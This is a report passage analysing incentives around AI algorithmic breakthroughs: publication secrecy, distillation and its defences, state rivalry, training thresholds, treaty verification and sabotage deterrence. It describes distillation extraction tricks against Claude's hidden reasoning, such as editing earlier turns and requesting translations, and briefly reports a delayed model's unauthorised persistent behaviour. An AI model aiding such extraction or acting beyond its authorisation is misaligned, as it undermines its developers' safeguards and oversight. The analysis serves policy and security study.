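Suppose two AI companies each use 100 chips, sell 400 worth of tokens a year and pay 2 a year for each chip, so each makes a yearly profit of 200. One bought its chips with borrowed money and owes 2 per chip every year, whatever happens to rents. The other rents at the market rate and can return chips at any time. Then someone finds a method that lets each chip produce twice as many tokens.

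If only one of the companies has the method, it needs only 50 chips to sell as much as before. A company that rents its chips returns the other 50, and one that owns them leases them out. Either way, its profit rises to 300.

If everyone has the method, competition halves the price of tokens. The table uses two elasticities from the earlier discussion of the rebound effect. It assumes that rents fall to 1 when customers respond weakly to the lower price, because chips stand idle, and rise to 3 when they respond strongly.

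| | Before | Only this company has the method | Everyone has it, elasticity 0.5 | Everyone has it, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips each company needs | 100 | 50 | 71 | 200 |
| Market rent per chip | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Each company's revenue | 400 | 400 | 283 | 800 |
| Owner's profit | 200 | 300 | 112 | 300 |
| Renter's profit | 200 | 300 | 212 | 200 |

With a weak response, the shared method costs the owner 88 and earns the renter 12. With a strong response, the owner gains 100 and the renter gains nothing. The two companies' results differ only by the change in rent on the owner's 100 chips. In practice, many renters fall between these two cases, because a company with a five-year contract is in the owner's position until the contract ends.

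Neither company does better by sharing the method than by keeping it, although the company that owns the chips does equally well either way when customers respond strongly. This gives leading companies a good reason to stop publishing their efficiency methods, whether or not they own the chips.

A chip seller's interest depends on the rebound. If the rebound is weak, the two companies together need 141 chips, down from 200, so the seller gets no new orders from them for a while. If it is strong, they need 400. A method that spreads widely also lets more companies build useful products, which gives the seller more customers and makes it less dependent on a few large ones.

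Suppose a follower with 10 chips and sales of 40 makes the discovery. If it keeps the method secret, it can sell twice as many tokens at the old price, so its revenue rises to 80. If it publishes, it sells twice as many at half the price and still earns 40. Publishing therefore costs the follower 40 in revenue, but with a weak response it costs the two larger companies 117 each. A follower that cares mainly about this year's profit would keep the secret, but one that wants to close the gap, attract staff or become the standard that others build on might accept the loss.

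Open weights suit such a follower especially well, because others can run its models on their own chips for customers the follower lacks the chips to serve. Open-weight models also put pressure on the leaders. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that if every company with closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41 percent of its market share in a year to open-weight models.

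A follower takes a bigger risk by publishing a method than by publishing weights. The leader usually has a better model already, so the weights add little, but it can run a good method on ten times as many chips as the follower. If the method gives larger gains at larger scale, publishing it may help the leader more than the follower.

### Limits on publication, and staff

Google owns a great many chips, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, now restricts the publication of its research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and a tougher internal review. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

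If a company embargoes a paper for six months and a rival needs three more to train a model with the method, the rival can't benefit from the paper until nine months after the discovery. But DeepSeek matched o1-preview in about four months without a paper to work from. An embargo therefore mainly protects methods that rivals would not guess from seeing the product.

Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), some senior DeepMind staff had to wait a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. By then, much of what they knew would be out of date.

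These publication limits may make it harder to keep people. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the most recent year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think the limits may have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

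The link between guarding research and losing staff looks weak, since Anthropic guards its research and hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025.

 

Secrecy is evidently only one of the reasons researchers leave. Current and former DeepMind staff also gave Nolan others, including cash offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration over Google's place in the race.

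### Hidden reasoning and defences against distillation

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. DeepSeek's prompts to Claude included requests to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. 许 reports Anthropic's measurements of this text's value in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Models distilled from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while models distilled from summaries scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a copy noticeably worse, but a company that shows summaries still reveals a lot that distillers can use.

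Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which had been a way to extract protected reasoning. It also uses separate software to block other extraction attempts, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these measures cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent.

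Whether extraction falls by 90 or 99 percent matters a lot. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. A 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what it takes to distil R1, while a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, too few by that standard. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

These defences cost Anthropic what it called meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, because it turned distillers away. It pointed out that distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing is easier for any single company. Competitors also share the benefit of blocking distillers, because a copy of Claude takes business from OpenAI and Google too. If only one company defends itself, distillers can switch to another company's model.

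*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies that distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It concludes that distillation significantly shortened their development time and lowered their costs.

### What a company loses by waiting

A company that holds back a finished model keeps its secret only until rivals catch up, and it loses sales in the meantime. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third. The replacement effect is fairly weak in this market because most of an old model's revenue will go to rivals if its developer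 doesn't replace it. A developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year.

By the same formula, a leading model held back for three months would launch with about half the market share it would otherwise have had. The loss in revenue would be smaller because the market is growing. If spending grows between threefold and 4.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has, the model would earn roughly 27 to 34 percent less over its life. These estimates come from a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of text. Large companies with long contracts switch more slowly, so a delay would lose less revenue from them.

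Revenue also pays for the next round of chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. It warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if the revenue doesn't come. A company that withholds too much for too long could lose its flow advantage, which matters more than any one model.

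Investors have sometimes funded years of unprofitable research, so a company could keep its best work private for a while. This became harder in late 2026, when investors grew impatient for returns.

### Using a breakthrough in private

A company's released models may also understate its lead. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* separates a released model, which loses almost all its share in a year, from the knowledge and methods used to build the next one. A developer's lead in capability shrinks much more slowly, by about 39 to 50 percent a year. A company can build on its knowledge and methods without selling anything.

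The case for keeping a model private is strongest when the model speeds up AI research itself. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and has a new model that doubles its pace of research. If it keeps the model private, then after a year it has made what used to be two years of progress while its rival has made one, and its lead has grown to 18 months. If it sells the model and the rival's pace doubles too, the rival is still behind by what used to be six months of progress, but it can now make that progress in three months, so the leader's lead in time has halved.

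In practice a rival would gain less than this, because it needs a lot of compute to make full use of such a model. Rivals are also building their own research models. The leader can sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself, which brings in revenue without giving rivals the speed-up.

Something like this seems to be happening. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Associated Press's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR credits AI with most of the increase. The acceleration became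 clear only when unreleased models were included, because the public models alone were also consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Anthropic's public account was also more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version included a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

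A rival or government that judges the race by released products may underestimate the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI race, assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible and start to earn money only some time after it develops them.

### Safety reasons and competitive reasons

Some restrictions are hard to explain as protection against competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for everyone, with safeguards that passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In November Anthropic kept this arrangement, opened Mythos to applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, and cut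 the price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Safety explains the restriction better than a wish to hide Anthropic's best work from rivals, even if working closely with the American government also helps the company's business. Anthropic sells that work to the public at a falling price, which a company trying to hide it would not do. The restriction covers skills that could help someone attack computers or misuse biology, and it leaves open most of the coding ability that distillers want.

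OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay cost OpenAI sales, which makes the explanation more believable. But OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it was useful to appear cautious. Outsiders also couldn't test the model.

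Other measures serve both purposes. Anthropic objects to distillation because the copies lack safeguards against misuse and because copying helps foreign companies keep pace with American ones. Either concern would justify hiding Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also shares signs of distillation with other AI companies and has urged them to adopt similar defences. That is consistent with a concern for safety, but also with leading companies' shared interest in holding off cheaper followers.

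Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to avoid speeding up its rivals whether it believed the race was dangerous or simply wanted to stay ahead.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the material removed. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but only METR and Anthropic know what it was.

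## When a state gains by pushing or restraining a breakthrough

The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report would interest the Chinese government as well as other AI companies. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, and American companies' methods add to that lead as long as they stay unpublished. A state in this position can push for an algorithmic breakthrough, hold one back, or try to agree on limits with its rival.

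### When a leap helps the state with more chips

Pushing makes most sense when a rival is close to the same discovery, because holding back would then only change who gets there first. It also helps if the state can keep the method secret long enough to use it. Another favorable condition is that the method works better with large amounts of compute, so that the state with more chips still benefits more once the secret is out. If the method needs new equipment, pushing makes more sense when the state can build that equipment faster than its rival.

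Suppose the leader has 100 chips and the rival has 20. A new training method makes the leader's large training runs ten times as efficient and the rival's smaller ones four times as efficient. The method works on the chips both sides already have, and the rival would find it on its own in a year. This example meets all four conditions.

Now suppose the method runs well only on a simpler chip, which the rival's own factories can make. One simple chip does the work of ten of today's chips, so the leader's stock is worth 10 simple chips and the rival's is worth 2. The rival would have taken years to find the method on its own, but it learns the secret after two months. Each state builds 30 simple chips a year from the day it has the method. The table shows the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the rival's.

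| | Method for large clusters | Method for simple chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 5 | 5 |
| While only the leader has it | 50 | up to 7.5 |
| A year after the rival learns it | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| If the leader holds back | 5 for a year, then 1.25 until it copies the rival, then 12.5 | 5 |

With the method for large clusters, the leader ends up at 12.5 whether it goes first or copies the rival. Going first gives it a year with a very large advantage and avoids a period when the rival is almost level. With the method for simple chips, the leader gives up a lead that would otherwise have lasted for years. Fisher's critics feared the same kind of loss, but Britain had shipyards that made up for it, and the leader here has no equivalent.

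At the growth rates used earlier, with chips increasing fourfold a year and methods improving 2.8-fold, a 5-fold advantage equals about eight months of growth. A 12.5-fold advantage equals a little over a year, and a 1.4-fold advantage less than two months.

### Whether chips or ideas decide

Anthropic thinks the United States can keep a long lead over China in AI if it protects its advantage in chips. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

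Anthropic argues that better algorithms are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them takes experiments that need compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that stricter controls would give the United States 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

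At the growth rates above, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of almost exactly 12 months, if China's methods are as good and its stock of chips grows as fast. A 24-month lead would require about a 125-fold advantage. The United States could reach that only if its methods were also about 11 times as efficient and stayed secret, or if China's stock grew much more slowly. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore probably depends on guarding ideas as well as chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules, as it did with Amodei's essay on DeepSeek.

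The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, argues in *Why America Wins* that companies constantly learn each other's methods, partly by hiring each other's researchers, so neither country can get far ahead in algorithms, and chips decide the race. A government could guard secrets better by isolating researchers on a military base, but many would quit. The project still expects China to be only three to six months behind through 2028, because China could put two thirds of its chips into one national effort while American chips stay divided among companies.

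The project also dismisses the idea that China could make up the difference with more researchers. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because experiments need chips. But if the same relation held for smaller increases, four times as many equally good researchers would nearly double the pace. That is a larger effect than the project allows for, although it doubts that China has such an advantage.

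Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, agrees that ideas spread quickly. The physics of nuclear weapons has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built them, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial products, and export controls have let some through and have changed with politics. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, at a time when 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters ran mainly on chips of that generation. Dotterrer argues that the United States can't treat breakthroughs as a stockpile and should compete on how fast its forces put new models to use, including on ships and at remote bases without a reliable connection to a data centre.

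In this report's terms, that is a case for relying on a flow advantage. Dotterrer probably overstates how openly the leading companies still publish, given measures such as DeepMind's embargo. But DeepSeek matched o1-preview without a paper to copy, so the conclusion doesn't depend on openness. The main disagreement with Anthropic is over whether the United States can keep chips out of China.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why a country short of chips can still produce good models. A single training run takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so China can give its best projects what they need, though this leaves less for running the models, for other companies and for experiments. On this view, the American lead lies mainly in how widely the United States can use AI, which a new training method would not take away.

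### What a temporary lead is worth

Even a leader that meets all four conditions may gain only a year or two. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with that time. Gwern expects that once the United States showed human-level AI was possible, China would declare an emergency and start its own race. The United States could try to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking or bombing it, placate China by sharing the technology, or grow fast for a year until China caught up. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the options that might make the lead permanent, and compares the situation to the atomic bomb. The United States built the bomb after its fear of a German one was no longer justified, which gave other countries a reason to want their own.

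*Decisive Economic Advantage*, the summary of a report on whether technological leads last, describes three ways a lead in AI could grow by itself. Better AI could speed up AI research, wide use could produce data that improves the models, or income from AI could pay for more chips. The report simulated a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. AI speeding up its own progress contributed to the lead in 96 percent of those runs. In 82 runs the lead became permanent without it, almost always through investment in chips.

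These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on which assumptions the report tested. The timing is more useful. The median run took about 14.5 years to reach the 100-fold gap when the lead grew through investment, and about ten when AI sped up its own progress, though some of those runs took three. A head start of a year or two is short by comparison, so it would help only if it set off growth that continued after the rival had the same method.

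In the simulations, a follower also does better with a weak response early than a strong one late. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, slowing the leader's research and access to chips prevented a decisive lead in over 90 percent of the cases driven by investment, but in only 12 percent of those driven by AI research. A rival that believed this would have good reason to act as soon as it suspected a breakthrough.

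Anthropic's answer to Gwern is that a lead gives democracies time to set rules for AI and strengthens their position in negotiations with China. That is a reasonable use of a year, but it depends on China accepting terms while still expecting to catch up.

### The state with fewer chips

A state with a fifth of its rival's chips needs methods five times as efficient to match it. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the state must be about 19 months ahead in algorithms and keep that lead secret. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States is, if anything, ahead in algorithms.

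For a state, as for a company, releasing finished models is safer than publishing methods, and it can also bring influence abroad. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, slightly weaker Chinese models on older chips in data centres around the world, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that rely on these models.

Open release also has drawbacks. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and that investors have questioned how the companies will make money. Chinese executives name a shortage of compute as one of their main constraints, and one described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge".

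A method for simple chips would help the state that is behind more than any other breakthrough would. In the example, that state could publish the method immediately and still cut the leader's advantage from 5-fold to 1.25-fold within a year. Its government therefore has more reason than the leader's to pay for research into unusual methods and hardware, even though most of that research will fail.

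The trailing state also has more to gain from an agreement to slow down together, since an enforced tie is better than losing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives this as one reason China might accept joint limits with the United States. The same reasoning makes the leader reluctant, unless it fears that the race endangers both.

### Export controls and training thresholds

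Algorithmic progress does little to weaken export controls meant to keep a rival behind, because both sides can use a shared improvement. It does much more to weaken controls meant to keep a rival from a particular capability, such as a model that can find software flaws. A state with a fifth of the leader's chips would reach the leader's present effective compute in about eight months. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises export controls by arguing that chips may limit who leads in AI research without being a good measure of who can build a weapon.

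Chip controls also have weaknesses unrelated to algorithms. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which was possible because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use.

A *training threshold* is a limit on the compute that a developer may use to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty built around two such thresholds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far beyond human ability would probably lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring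 for runs above 10²². The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce it. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

The ban would already cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how that range would affect the two thresholds.

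| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold after one year that would allow the same capability as 10²⁴ today | Time until an unmonitored run of 10²² matches a run of 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

Governments can lower a threshold, but only by watching ever smaller groups of chips. Ten H100s need about two weeks to do 10²² operations, so 16 would need more than two years to do 10²⁴. After two years of efficiency tripling annually, those 16 chips could reach the capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations in about three months.

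Thresholds also miss improvements made after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can improve a model by giving it more time to think, distilling a stronger one into it, or fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

Barnett describes both algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse. A government can buy back chips or move them to monitored sites, but it can't make people forget a method. A dangerous model would also be almost impossible to take back. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model could run on a few, and its weights would fit on a single disk, so other governments could never be sure that every copy was gone. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends that governments start now by tracking chips and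 keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few companies. Those steps require little sacrifice and leave the larger decision open.

### Agreements and limits on research

To check an agreement, inspectors first have to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that inspectors could count chips in known data centres immediately, but that most of the more technical methods need years of development. One promising idea is to connect chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside, so that they can answer users' questions but can't join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress and training spread over many sites as two of the main difficulties.

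Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Ordinary progress would gradually make the chip limits useless, and a sudden advance could do so with little warning. A method unlike today's might also need very few chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would let progress continue through better algorithms.

Small experiments would be hard to catch. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study took no more than eight H100s, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. His 28 verification methods include paying whistleblowers, interviewing researchers, searching premises and using AI to review companies' code. Perhaps the most useful is to check training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar algorithms.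 A hidden team might find a new algorithm with a few chips, but it would have trouble using it at full scale without being noticed. This check works worst for algorithms that need very little compute, which would do the most damage to an agreement.

Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can now advance the most capable models, few enough to monitor. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI systems take over the research, a hidden data centre will be enough to continue it, and there may be no human researchers to interview. This problem is more pressing than when Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, because AI already does a large share of the research.

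These powers also raise political and legal objections. Scher warns that governments could use them to suppress dissent or legitimate science. Mark and Scher (2025) expect in *Governing AI R&D* that US courts would treat classifying AI research as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The Atomic Energy Act made nuclear weapons research secret by default, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. According to *Article VIII*, a draft treaty clause with commentary from If Anyone Builds It, a 1979 case over an article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

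The AI Futures Project proposes almost the opposite for algorithms. Its Plan A would also put chips under joint American and Chinese control, but would make nearly all AI research public. Each side could see what the other was doing and ask for dangerous work to stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander reports the project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan would stop working once academic-grade computers could train a dangerous model.

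Publishing everything would also give new methods to any hidden programme, and it would set the leader back. A METR employee who likes the idea writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it would wipe out valuable company secrets and a large part of the United States' lead over China. The draft treaty would also take away much of that lead, by stopping the large training runs in which extra chips matter most.

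Restraint by one country alone achieves much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is close to the eight-month lead that a fivefold advantage in chips provides. A chip leader can therefore pause briefly to check whether a new model is safe without falling behind, but a long pause requires an agreement. Verifying an agreement is also easier before a breakthrough than after it, as it was with the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles.

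### Sabotage before a leap is complete

A rival that expects to fall permanently behind may not wait for an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a proposal that Hendrycks and colleagues call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disrupt any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through cyberattacks or tampering with models and, in the worst case, by destroying data centres. The threat alone might persuade both sides to go slowly.

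Sabotage changes the value of a leap to the leader. In the earlier example, the method for large clusters raises the leader's advantage from eight months to about 19 while it stays secret. Suppose that the rival discovers the project before it is finished, with probability d, and does enough damage to wipe out the lead. The leader's expected lead is then

19 × (1 − d) months

This exceeds the eight months it already has only if d is below about 0.58. Counting the risk of war would make the acceptable probability much lower. The leader also has more to lose from an exchange of attacks on data centres, because its advantage consists of large buildings full of chips that a rival can find by satellite.

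Secrecy lowers the chance of discovery, but it also makes a rival less certain of what is happening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. A leader that hides a project too well may provoke an attack on suspicion. It therefore has reason to hide how its method works while letting the rival see roughly how large its training runs are and what its models can do.

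According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if both sides protect their projects well against hackers and spies, missile strikes become the only remaining threat, and a crisis could escalate quickly. But weak security lets terrorists and smaller states steal the models too.

A training method that needed few chips would undermine deterrence between rivals. They can watch each other now because advanced training takes thousands of chips in large buildings. If a small cluster were enough, neither side could see the other's work or know what to attack. The leader would lose both the protection its chips provide and its ability to deter a secret rival project.
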